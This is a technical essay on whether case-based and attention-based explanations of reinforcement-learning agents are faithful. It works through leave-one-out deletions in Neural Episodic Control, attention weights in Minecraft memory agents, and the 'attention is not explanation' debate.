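# Retrieval-based explanations of sequential decisions and whether they are faithful

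## What these explanations claim and how an intervention tests them

A retrieval-based explanation accounts for an agent's action by citing past cases, which are records of earlier situations with what the agent did in them or how they turned out. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from image classification, in which a program calls a picture a cat because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". People find such reasons easy to follow because they often argue from precedent themselves. But the explanation is faithful only if the cases contributed to the action in the way the explanation describes. Inspecting the cases can't establish this, because it is a question about what caused the action.

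Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction in a corridor, and its screen shows three very similar junctions where it turned left earlier. The screen would look the same whether the robot turned left because of those three, as an engineer watching will probably conclude, or never consulted them. A separate program could have searched an archive for matching pictures after the robot turned.

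### The vocabulary of acting agents

Research on such explanations uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, which for the robot means its position, its speed and what is in front of it. An *action* is something the agent can do next, such as turning left. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, say +1 for reaching the right door and −1 for hitting a wall. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. Many policies give every action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. Each action leads to a new state, and a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

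A program needs a measure of similarity to find similar states. It usually runs each state through a network and keeps the list of numbers the network computes, called the state's *embedding*. States with nearby embeddings count as similar. This similarity depends on the network, so two junctions that look alike to a person can have embeddings that are far apart.

In *offline* reinforcement learning the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, while in *online* reinforcement learning it collects its own. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual online loop. The current policy acts for a while and records what happens in a buffer, training on that buffer updates the policy, and the new policy collects the next batch.

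### One display, three claims

An engineer could interpret the robot's screen in three ways. The *resemblance claim* is that the three cases are similar to the present state. The *reading claim* is that the robot looked up the cases in a store (a collection it can search while running) and that they affected the computation that produced the left turn. The *training claim* is that the policy turns left here because it was trained on those cases.

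Any of these can hold without the others. For example, pictures from another robot's archive may closely resemble the junction even though this robot has neither read them nor learned from them.

Many language-model agents normally read past episodes without training. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose weights stay frozen while a store of past episodes grows. For each new task, the system fetches some episodes and puts them into the model's input. These episodes may not resemble the task, because the model will process whatever a poor retriever supplies. They may also have no effect on what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues found that the agents often ignored condensed summaries of past episodes, even when the input held no other record of experience. A log showing that the lookup took place is therefore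 not enough to support the reading claim.

A training example can influence a decision without resembling the case being decided. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) retrained only the top layer of a pretrained image network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They then estimated how much each picture had helped the network recognise one particular fish, using influence functions, which estimate from gradients the effect of removing a training example, without retraining the model. Some of the most helpful pictures were of dogs that looked very different from the fish by the network's own measure. In a simpler classifier trained on the same data, nearby fish mostly helped, nearby dogs mostly hurt, and distant pictures had almost no influence. Whether the nearest cases are also the ones that shaped the decision therefore depends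 on the model.

It can also depend on when one looks. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues followed the habit of slowing down close behind another car, and scored each training record by how strongly its gradient pushed towards that habit. Early on, the top records were ones in which slowing down had seemed to pay off, or another action had seemed not to, largely regardless of the traffic. Later the top records came from situations like the target one. As learning levelled off, most scores settled near zero and the pattern dissolved into noise. A display of nearest neighbours would have matched the scores only in the middle stretch. (The scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, as Hu and colleagues concede, so they are suggestive about causes and no more.)

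Work on language models makes a similar distinction. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates sources that support an output from training sources that influenced the model to produce it. A web page can confirm that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across without having been in the training data. Corroborative attribution corresponds roughly to the resemblance claim, and contributive attribution to the training claim.

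### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

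Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when someone acts on the supposed reasoning, as in their example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful account of it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that after-the-fact rationalisations of an agent's behaviour may raise people's trust without giving them grounds for it.

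Past cases are especially likely to look like a good explanation even when they didn't cause the decision. A search for the nearest of a million recorded states will nearly always return something that looks right, because it selects for similarity. The actions will usually match too. A competent robot turns left at most junctions that call for a left turn, so the neighbours of this junction will mostly show left turns whatever mechanism produced them. The engineer should therefore expect three good matches equally whether or not the cases caused the turn.

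Hanawa and colleagues ranked training examples by their similarity to each test input, once using a trained network and once using a network with random weights. When the similarity score compared raw inputs, the two rankings were identical because the score didn't use the network. A robot's screen that worked this way would show the same three junctions for a skilled policy and for one that steers at random. Scores based on gradients or on embeddings from the network's last hidden layer passed the test. Passing shows that the network affects which cases are retrieved. This is a minimum requirement, because the test doesn't check whether those cases affect the network's output.

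The same experiments tested plausibility separately, by checking whether the top-ranked example belonged to the class the model had predicted. It did 99.6% of the time on average when examples were ranked by the cosine similarity of gradients, but only 37% of the time with influence functions, though both methods had passed the randomisation test. Hanawa and colleagues attribute the low figure to a few examples with very large gradients, which influence functions retrieved almost regardless of the input. So neither an odd-looking example nor a plausible one is a sign of faithfulness.

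Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying like any other, so even an agent that must look up cases in a built-in store in order to act would need a test. They also ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, because every explanation leaves something out and a search for counterexamples will always find one. For the robot, it is therefore more useful to ask how much of the left turn the three cases account for, and in which states.

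### Where to intervene

Answering that requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system to see whether the action changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. Behavioural faithfulness can be assessed from observed traces, while mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention. If an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the written reasoning, the path planned by a mechanistically faithful model must turn right, and the camera image must not bypass the reasoning and return the path to the old lane. The equivalent test for the robot is to replace the three left turns with three right turns.

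There are three places to make such a change, and each answers a different question.

| Place | What the experimenter changes | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved set | The cases that reach the agent for this one decision | Would it have acted differently had it read other cases just now? |
| Store | The collection that the agent searches, now and later | Would it have acted differently had this case not been in its memory? |
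| Training data | The examples behind the weights, followed by retraining | Would training without this case have produced a policy that acts differently here? |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) treats a language model with a memory as a chain in which the store and the query determine the retrieved set, and the retrieved set and the query determine the output. The store-level comparison compares the store with a given memory to the store without it. The retrieval-level comparison compares forcing the memory into the retrieved set, where it replaces the lowest-ranked item, with forcing it out, where the best item not yet retrieved replaces it. The number of retrieved items stays constant, so the comparison doesn't mix up the effect of the memory's content with the effect of input length.

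If the retriever would have fetched a case for a decision, deleting the case from the store has the same effect on that decision as forcing it out of the retrieved set, because the next-best case moves up either way. Deleting a case that the retriever would never have fetched has no effect, however useful the case would have been to an agent that read it. When deletion has no effect, it can therefore mean either that the case was not useful or that the agent never read it.

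Neither edit changes the network's weights. During training, information from past cases enters the weights, where it affects later decisions without any lookup. This is called amortisation. If the robot's three junctions were also in its training data, it could still turn left after an experimenter emptied the store. That result would count against the reading claim but would not test the training claim.

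### The leave-one-out effect and what it measures

The simplest intervention removes one case. Let $D$ be the set of cases at the chosen place (retrieved set, store or training data), and let $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the whole process runs with $D$. The *leave-one-out effect* of case $i$ on that action is

$$\Delta_i(a, s) = \pi_D(a \mid s) - \pi_{D \setminus i}(a \mid s).$$

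A positive value means the case made the action more likely. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines the effect of a training case as the loss on a test example after training without the case, minus the loss after training with it. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the action, this is the same comparison on a logarithmic scale.

Measuring $\Delta_i$ takes one more pass through the agent for a retrieved set, but for training data it takes retraining, usually many times, because even two training runs on identical data produce different networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of retrained models grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with small networks in which the outputs after removing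 different single examples were so noisy and so similar that predicted and actual effects hardly correlated. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed small shifts, which the prediction method captured.

A zero can also mislead when the decision is overdetermined. If any one of the three junctions is enough to produce the left turn, removing a single one changes nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples often have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. It therefore makes sense to remove all three together as well, and to test whether the left turn still occurs when only those three are kept.

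Researchers also differ in what they measure after the change, and the measurements are not interchangeable. Suppose the robot always takes its most probable action, and removing a case lowers the probability of "left" from 0.90 to 0.60. The robot still turns left. At another junction, removing a case lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, and the robot turns right instead. A count of changed actions would include only the second removal, even though its effect on the probability was fifteen times smaller.

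Task success is a less direct measure of a case's influence than the action itself. The robot may turn right, go round the block and still reach the same door, so its action can change without affecting its success. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by changes in behaviour but report mostly changes in task performance. On one set of 100 questions, an agent scored 62 with its retrieved trajectories and 63 with trajectories from unrelated tasks. The agent may have given nearly the same answers both times, or many answers may have changed, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. A steady success rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored its cases. A sharp fall is better evidence that the cases mattered, though it does not show which actions they affected. Hu and colleagues separate effects on actions from effects on success by using two targets, the log-probability of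 one action in one state and a proxy for the agent's total reward.

### When one action changes the next state

Unlike an image classifier, whose answer doesn't affect the next image it gets, a robot that turns right instead of left reaches a junction it would otherwise never have seen. From then on, every comparison with the original run mixes the effect of the missing case with the effect of the different surroundings.

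One way to separate them is to restore the situation just before the decision, remove the case, and record only the next action. For a policy that depends only on its current observation, feeding in the recorded observation again is enough. If the agent carries a running memory, the experimenter must also restore that memory.

The alternative is to compare whole runs from the same starting point, with and without the case. This captures consequences that a single decision can't show, such as a wrong turn that prevents the robot from making its delivery. But differences accumulate during a run, because the agent retrieves other cases in new surroundings and, if it saves its experiences, soon has a different store. Two runs can also diverge by chance without any intervention, so the comparison needs repeated runs under both conditions. In online learning, differences start accumulating during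 training because, as *RL-IF* (2026) stresses, one sample affects later updates and the data that the altered policy then collects.

Even if whole runs show that a case affected the delivery, they don't show at which junction. The experimenter could find the junction by restarting the original run from each recorded state with the case removed, which would take at least one extra trial per step.

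## Neural Episodic Control and its stored action values

An agent that chooses its actions only by looking up past cases should be the best candidate for a faithful retrieval-based explanation. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes an early one for video games. For each action, the agent keeps a table of the states in which it took that action and the highest return that followed each. (The return is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode.) To estimate an action's value, the agent uses the stored return if the table contains the exact current state, and otherwise averages the returns of the nearest stored states, 11 of them in the Atari games. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. It found exact matches for about 10% to 60% of state-action pairs, depending on the Atari game, but for fewer than 0.1% in three-dimensional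 environments. A stored return can rise but never fall, so after one lucky run the agent may keep repeating an action that usually turns out badly.

### From the camera image to the turn

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, kept the lookup, but their agent also learns its measure of similarity and revises its stored returns. Suppose the delivery robot worked this way. At the junction, a neural network turns the camera image into an embedding $h$. The robot has a separate memory for each action, and every entry in it consists of a key and a value. The key $h_i$ is the embedding of a past state in which the robot took that action, and the value $v_i$ is an estimate of the return that followed. The robot searches each memory for the 50 keys nearest to $h$, and weights each neighbour by an inverse-distance kernel:

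$$k(h, h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2 + \delta}, \qquad Q(s, a) = \frac{\sum_i k(h, h_i)\, v_i}{\sum_i k(h, h_i)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the weighted average of the values in the memory for action $a$, and the robot takes the action with the highest $Q$. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, and then no stored case explains the action. The constant $\delta$ is 0.001, which caps a neighbour's weight at 1,000, so an exact match outweighs 49 neighbours at squared distance 1 combined by about twenty to one. When all the neighbours are far away, the weights are more even. Pritzel and colleagues wanted this because a Gaussian kernel would have put nearly all the weight on the closest case.

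The robot then writes the new experience to memory. Model-Free Episodic Control stored the actual return of a whole episode, but Pritzel and colleagues found that a mixture of actual rewards and estimates worked better. The robot therefore adds up the next 100 rewards and estimates the rest by querying its own memories at the state it has reached by then:

$$y = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{99}\, r_{t+99} + \gamma^{100} \max_{b} Q(s_{t+100}, b).$$

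The last term is the highest estimate for any action $b$ in that later state, and the discount $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count for less. If the key is already in memory, the robot moves the old value part of the way towards the new estimate, $v_i \leftarrow v_i + \alpha\,(y - v_i)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a stored value of 10 and a new estimate of 4 would give 7. Gradient training on recent experience also adjusts the network, the stored keys and the stored values. Once a memory holds 500,000 entries, each new one overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing as a neighbour.

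The memory made learning much faster. After 10 million frames, the agent's median score over 57 Atari games was 54.6% of a human player's, compared with 45.4% for Model-Free Episodic Control and 22.4% for Prioritised Replay, a strong agent that acts from a network alone. By 40 million frames, Prioritised Replay was ahead, 89.0% to 83.3%. Pritzel and colleagues built the agent to learn quickly and report no tests in which they deleted cases to explain an action. But the formula is simple enough that one can work out by hand what a deletion would do.

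### Six cases and four deletions

Take a robot with three neighbours per action, and leave out $\delta$, so that a case's weight is one over its squared distance. The memory for Left returns cases A and B, both at squared distance 1 with value 10, and case C, at squared distance 4 with value 2. The memory for Right returns D, at squared distance 1 with value 9, and E and F, both at squared distance 4 with value 6. The two estimates are

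$$Q(\text{Left}) = \frac{10 + 10 + 0.25 \times 2}{2.25} = 9.11, \qquad Q(\text{Right}) = \frac{9 + 0.25 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 6}{1.5} = 8.0,$$

and the robot turns left. The table gives the estimates after various deletions, with nothing taking the place of the deleted cases.

| Deleted | Left | Right | The robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.11 | 8.0 | left |
| A | 8.4 | 8.0 | left |
| A and B | 2.0 | 8.0 | right |
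| E and F | 9.11 | 9.0 | left |
| A, E and F | 8.4 | 9.0 | right |

A and B overdetermine the turn, since either is enough to keep Left ahead. An engineer who deletes one case at a time and watches the robot will conclude that neither mattered. Checking the value estimates after each deletion is better, but still misleading. Deleting A or B alone reduces Left's lead over Right, which is 1.11, by 0.71. Deleting both reduces it by 7.11, about five times the sum of the separate effects.

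A better approach is to look for the smallest set of cases whose deletion changes the choice, which here is A and B together. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) do this for the training data of text classifiers in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. They use the size of this set to measure robustness, because a prediction that depends on very few examples deserves less confidence.

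The cases for Right also helped to cause the left turn. E and F are memories of right turns that went less well than D, and they lower Right's estimate from 9.0 to 8.0. Without them, removing A would be enough to flip the choice. A screen that shows only the robot's earlier left turns would omit E and F. It would also present C as support for the turn, although C lowers Left's estimate, which would be 10 without it. Explaining even this small decision takes all six cases, and a complete explanation with 50 neighbours for each of four actions would take 200.

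*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) stores much less, keeping only the best action found so far for each state and its return. It often retrieves a single neighbour. This makes the explanation short enough to read, but the agent compared the actions when it wrote the entry and did not keep the returns of the worse ones, so readers cannot inspect them.

### What fills the empty slot

The deletions in the table did not replace the deleted cases. If an engineer deletes A from the store and lets the robot search again, the next-nearest left turn, G, takes its place. If G is at squared distance 5 and has value 10, Left's estimate is 8.62 and the robot still turns left. If G's value is 2 instead, the estimate is 7.52 and the robot turns right. So whether deleting A changes the action can depend on a case that was not used in the original decision. To measure what A itself contributed to this turn,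 the engineer should set its weight to zero and not search again.

Refilling can also make a decision hard to overturn. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) replaced the last step of a trained language model with a majority vote among the five nearest training examples, with little loss of accuracy. They then removed the nearest examples that agreed with the prediction, one after another, until the prediction changed. The median number of removals was 211 in a task about toxic language with 6,980 training examples, and 77.5 in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Only five examples vote at a time, but there were usually many similar ones to replace those removed.

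### Is such an agent faithful by construction?

Su and colleagues claim that their explanations are faithful by construction, because the classifier necessarily used the examples shown. They say an explanation loses fidelity only if its designer chooses to show fewer examples than the classifier used. Their claim applies to the vote among neighbours, not to the original language model, which may predict something else.

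The same argument applies to the last step of Neural Episodic Control. Given the keys and values, the neighbours determine every estimate exactly, and anyone with the list can recompute it. The same cannot be said of agents that learn how to use their neighbours, such as a Go-playing agent that feeds similar positions into a further network, or of neighbours looked up for an ordinary classifier after the fact. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) tested after-the-fact neighbours by removing a test input's nearest neighbours from the training data and retraining from scratch. Some predictions changed, but removing more neighbours did not reliably have a larger effect.

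The argument fails for the embedding. A counts as near to the present junction because the network gives the two states similar embeddings, which it learned to do from everything the robot trained on. The network may have learned to ignore the colour of the walls from a state that is never retrieved, and without that state A might have been too far away to matter. Deleting A from the store doesn't undo A's effect on the network either. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiments. They had fine-tuned the language model on all the training data, and removing examples changed only the vote.

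This problem comes from learning the embedding, which some episodic agents don't do. One version of Blundell and colleagues' agent multiplies the image by a fixed random matrix. Emukpere, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2021), in *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control*, used the raw state as the key in a small four-room environment, and report that learning an embedding had not yet worked well there. In Atari, though, a fixed projection hurts performance. Pritzel and colleagues credit the learned embedding for much of their agent's advantage over its forerunner, especially in games where a few pixels determine which action is best.

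The stored values are also easy to misread. A screen that shows A with the number 10 beside it suggests that the robot once turned left at that junction and went on to collect 10. In Model-Free Episodic Control this would be true, because the number is the return from one actual episode. In Neural Episodic Control, the value the robot first writes already includes an estimate from other memories, weighted by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Later visits and gradient training then change it. The first left turn at A may have ended in a collision, and the 10 may have come entirely from later attempts. If the engineer deletes one of the memories that fed into A's value, that memory's contribution stays in the 10.

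The entry also contains only an embedding and a number, so a designer who wanted to show the engineer a junction would have to keep a separate archive of images. Even then, gradient training can move a key away from the embedding of the image it came from. Some variants also merge cases. *Model-Free Episodic Control with Online State Aggregation* (Pinto, 2020) saves space by averaging a new state into its nearest stored neighbour when their positions and returns are both close enough. The resulting entry summarises several events and may match none of them.

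The robot's screen can therefore list exactly the entries that produced the estimate and still show the wrong past events as the cause of the left turn.

### A memory turned into a list of key decisions

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, used an agent's memory to explain a whole task rather than one action. They wanted a short list of the decisions that matter, like the main steps of a recipe, and distinguished this from explaining why the agent made each decision.

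Their agent combines a network with a small memory. Blakeman and Mareschal (2019), in *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning*, describe the design. In a grid world of 100 squares the memory has 36 units, each with a location and its own value estimates. The agent finds the unit closest to its present state and blends that unit's estimate with the network's:

$$V = \beta\, V_{\text{memory}} + (1 - \beta)\, V_{\text{network}}.$$

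The weight $\beta$ is close to 1 when the unit is very near and falls towards 0 with distance. The units start at random locations and move towards visited states, taking larger steps where the network's predictions are worse. The memory therefore concentrates on regions that are hard for the network to evaluate. But a unit's location results from many small moves, so it may not be a state the agent ever visited.

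To make the list, Blakeman and Mareschal ran the trained agent through one more trial and recorded the closest unit, $\beta$ and the action at each step. For each unit they kept only the step with the highest $\beta$, and they dropped every step where $\beta$ was 0.5 or less. They then gave the list to new agents, which used the listed action and $\beta$ whenever they came close enough to a listed location.

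In two grid worlds, new agents with a list from a fully trained agent solved the task in about 250 episodes, far sooner than agents without one. Lists from earlier in training also sped up learning, but the agents that used them usually ended up with lower scores. Agents with a list also did better on average and learned more steadily in a second task, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The lists had the same effect on agents of a different type that had no episodic memory of their own.

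These results show that the lists contain good advice, but not that the memories caused the first agent's actions. Correct pairs of states and actions would help a learner wherever they came from. An observer could write down a few good moves by an agent with no memory, and a new agent could learn from those too.

Blakeman and Mareschal also gave some agents a random selection from the unpruned record, of the same length as the real list. These agents did only slightly worse than those given the real list in the grid worlds, but much worse on the hill. $\beta$ measures distance, and a low value means that the first agent took the recorded action some way from the location in the list. The random selection therefore contained actions paired with the wrong places. That alone could explain why it was poorer advice, so the comparison doesn't show that the first agent relied on the memories with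 high $\beta$.

A more basic problem with the hill example is that deleting the whole memory before the trial that produced the list would have left the car's policy unchanged. The blended value selects actions only in versions of the agent that don't learn a separate policy. For tasks like this one, where the action can be any amount of force, the 2020 journal version of Blakeman and Mareschal's earlier paper uses one network to choose the action and another to estimate how good the state is, and blends the memory only into the estimate. That estimate guides learning, which was switched off during the trial. Other designs also use memory mainly for training. *Learning From Failures* (2026) distinguishes robot controllers whose episodic memory guides updates to value estimates from one that uses stored trajectories to guide action choice directly.

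In the grid worlds the agent does use the memory to choose its moves, so an experimenter could test the list by deleting a listed unit, putting the agent back on the same square and seeing whether it still made the same move. A different move would show that the unit had mattered, but the same move would be harder to interpret, because the network trains on the blended values and may have absorbed what the unit contributed.

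## Memory networks in Minecraft and their attention weights

In Neural Episodic Control, every stored case has a single number, so an engineer can work out what each case adds to a decision. Other agents store vectors and learn how to use them. Designers often explain these agents by showing their *attention weights*, the proportions in which an agent mixes its memories at each step. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016) shows them for agents that search for goals in the video game's mazes. The memories are frames from the current episode rather than from earlier ones, but the display suggests the same reading claim as the robot's screen, that the agent looked up this frame and the frame affected what it did.

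### From frames to action values

Suppose the agent has reached the end of a corridor and must choose between a red block and a blue one. An indicator block at the start of the corridor was yellow if red is the right choice and green if blue is, but it is now out of sight. An image-processing network turns every frame into a vector of features $e$. Two learned matrices turn the features of each of the last $M$ frames into a key and a value:

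$$k_i = W^{\text{key}} e_{t-i}, \qquad v_i = W^{\text{val}} e_{t-i}.$$

The agent also computes a *context vector* $h_t$ for the present moment. It takes the inner product of $h_t$ with each key, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The retrieved vector $o_t$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h_t \cdot k_j)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i p_i\, v_i.$$

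A frame whose score is 2.2 higher than another's gets about nine times the weight. No frame gets exactly zero, which is why researchers call this *soft* attention. The retrieved vector and the context together give one value for each of six actions, such as moving forward or looking left:

$$q_t = W^{q} f(W^{h} h_t + o_t),$$

where $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero in half of the units. Reward is the only training signal, so the agent has to learn for itself which frames to retrieve.

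Oh and colleagues built three versions that compute the context differently. The Memory Q-Network (MQN) uses only the current frame. The recurrent version (RMQN) uses an LSTM, a network that carries a state from step to step. The feedback version (FRMQN) also feeds the previously retrieved vector into the LSTM, so one retrieval can influence the next.

### Longer corridors and new patterns

Oh and colleagues trained the agents on corridors of 5, 7 and 9 blocks and tested them on corridors of up to 40. In a second task the agent sees two rooms with coloured floor patterns and must go to the blue block if the patterns match and to the red block if they differ. The table gives each agent's percentage of correct choices. Two of the agents, DQN and DRQN, have no memory to search. DQN receives only the last 12 frames, and DRQN has an LSTM.

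| Agent | 9 blocks (trained) | 30 blocks | 40 blocks | New room patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 99.0 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 |
| DRQN | 98.4 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| MQN | 98.0 | 97.9 | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| RMQN | 94.6 | 87.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| FRMQN | 100.0 | 98.1 | 89.0 | 91.8 |

MQN scored 99% on the room patterns it had trained on. Oh and colleagues suspect it memorised blends of the two patterns, because a weighted sum is a poor basis for comparing them, whereas FRMQN could compare them over several steps.

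In larger, randomly generated mazes with an indicator, both recurrent memory agents succeeded 63.4% of the time, against 49.4% for DQN and 38.5% for DRQN. When the maze had no indicator to remember and the agent only had to find the blue block, DQN did as well as FRMQN (70% and 69%).

Oh and colleagues then plotted FRMQN's attention weights along sample runs. In a long corridor, attention focused sharply on the indicator frame, and only once the agent had reached the end. In the pattern task, it moved gradually from one room to the other. They interpreted the corridor plot as implying that the agent had learned a general strategy of looking up the indicator when it has to choose. They also noted that MQN and RMQN had blurrier attention and went to the wrong block more often in long corridors. *Neural Map* (2017) similarly reports that a maze agent attended faintly to the place where it had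 seen the indicator, and interprets this as the agent using retrieval to keep track of the indicator.

The success rates are better evidence than the pictures. MQN computes its context from the current frame alone, so at the end of a 30-block corridor the indicator's colour almost certainly reached the decision through the memory, unless the agent had found a trick such as walking backwards after a green indicator. This doesn't establish which remembered frame supplied the colour, because several early frames may show the indicator. DRQN managed 9-block corridors with an LSTM alone, so in a short corridor FRMQN could put a sharp weight on the indicator frame and still get the colour from its LSTM.

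### What a weight leaves out

The attention weights depend on the context and the keys, not the values. If an experimenter set every value to zero at the end of the corridor, the attention weights for that step would stay the same, but the memory would contribute nothing. A weight of 0.9 shows only that nine tenths of the mixture came from that frame's value vector.

This example uses an agent with two memories and omits $f$, so that contributions add up. The context adds 0.5 to Red and nothing to Blue. Frame A shows a bare corridor wall. It has weight 0.9, and at full weight it would add 2.0 to Red and 2.1 to Blue. Frame B shows the green indicator. It has weight 0.1, and at full weight it would add nothing to Red and 10 to Blue.

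| Change | Red | Blue | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.89 | blue |
| A's value set to zero | 0.50 | 1.00 | blue |
| B's value set to zero | 2.30 | 1.89 | red |
| A removed, softmax run again | 0.50 | 10.00 | blue |
| B removed, softmax run again | 2.50 | 2.10 | red |

The indicator decides the choice, although an attention picture would highlight the wall. A adds $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ to Blue's lead, and B adds $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$. The last two rows show a complication like the refilled slot in Neural Episodic Control. When the experimenter removes a frame, the softmax redistributes its weight to the others, so removing A raises Blue's lead from 0.59 to 9.5 even though A had added slightly to that lead.

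Multiplying each weight by its gradient (how fast the output changes as the weight grows) gives the right ranking here. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises a 2019 test on text classifiers in which Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon the prediction flipped. Weights combined with gradients predicted a word's importance better than weights alone. In the Minecraft agents, $f$ makes contributions interact, so this product is only an approximation.

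Nearly identical attention weights can also accompany opposite behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. When the models were strongly inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in runs where they used it and 1.2% in runs where they obeyed.

### The dispute over text classifiers

Researchers in natural language processing argued about such displays in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that compute a vector for each word of a text and combine them using attention weights to make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explained the predictions, heavily weighted words should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

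Neither held consistently. With a recurrent encoder, the average rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects ranged from −0.01 to 0.47 across their datasets. When they shuffled the weights within a text, many predictions barely changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same output. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Hospital notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, as shuffling changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words in the notes are decisive.

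Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set the adversarial weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with components trained together with the rest of the model. A binary classifier also reduces a review of some 179 words to one number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same answer. Finding a second explanation therefore doesn't make the first one false.

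They first tested whether the models needed attention. Giving every word equal weight barely lowered the scores on two news datasets, so they dropped those as test cases. On the diabetes notes, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained complete models to match the original predictions with different, "adversarial" attention weights. This worked, though these weights could not be moved as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had been. To compare the two sets of weights, they imposed each on a simpler model that processes every word separately. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversarial weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights were also clearly better on film reviews, but not on notes about anaemia.

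So the original weights usually contain information about which words matter for the task. But the original model's prediction may not have depended on those words, just as Blakeman and Mareschal's lists could help a new learner without having guided the first one. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

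Neither paper tested an agent. The logical point still applies to agents, as the two-frame example shows, but the weak correlations may not. A recurrent encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, so attention can move to another word with little loss of information. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes words separately, the correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects was about 0.375 higher on average. The Minecraft agents encode each frame separately, so their weights may track the effects of frames better than the text models' weights tracked the effects of words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test would also be easy to run on an agent, by retraining it with equal weights on all frames and checking whether it still finds the right block.

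### Editing the memory of a trained agent

Oh and colleagues didn't edit a trained agent's memory, but one could stop MQN at the end of the corridor after a yellow indicator and replace the values of the indicator frames with values from green ones, leaving the keys unchanged. The attention weights would stay the same. If the agent then went to the blue block, that would show that the content of those frames decided its choice.

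Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, mostly on robots. *Chameleon* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design. Its robot learned from human demonstrations and retrieves memories by soft attention. In one task, the robot adds seasonings in a set order and has to remember which it has already added, because the scene looks much the same after each one. Guo and colleagues held the query fixed and edited the stored traces. The robot's choice agreed with the relevant trace 93% of the time with the memory intact and 87% of the time after they swapped in a different trace, so the choice mostly followed the new content. Agreement fell to 40% when they removed the relevant trace and stayed at 90% when they removed irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that the robot uses what it retrieves, but it wouldn't justify showing a user one past frame, because each trace is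 a running summary of one stream of features, such as a patch of the camera image.

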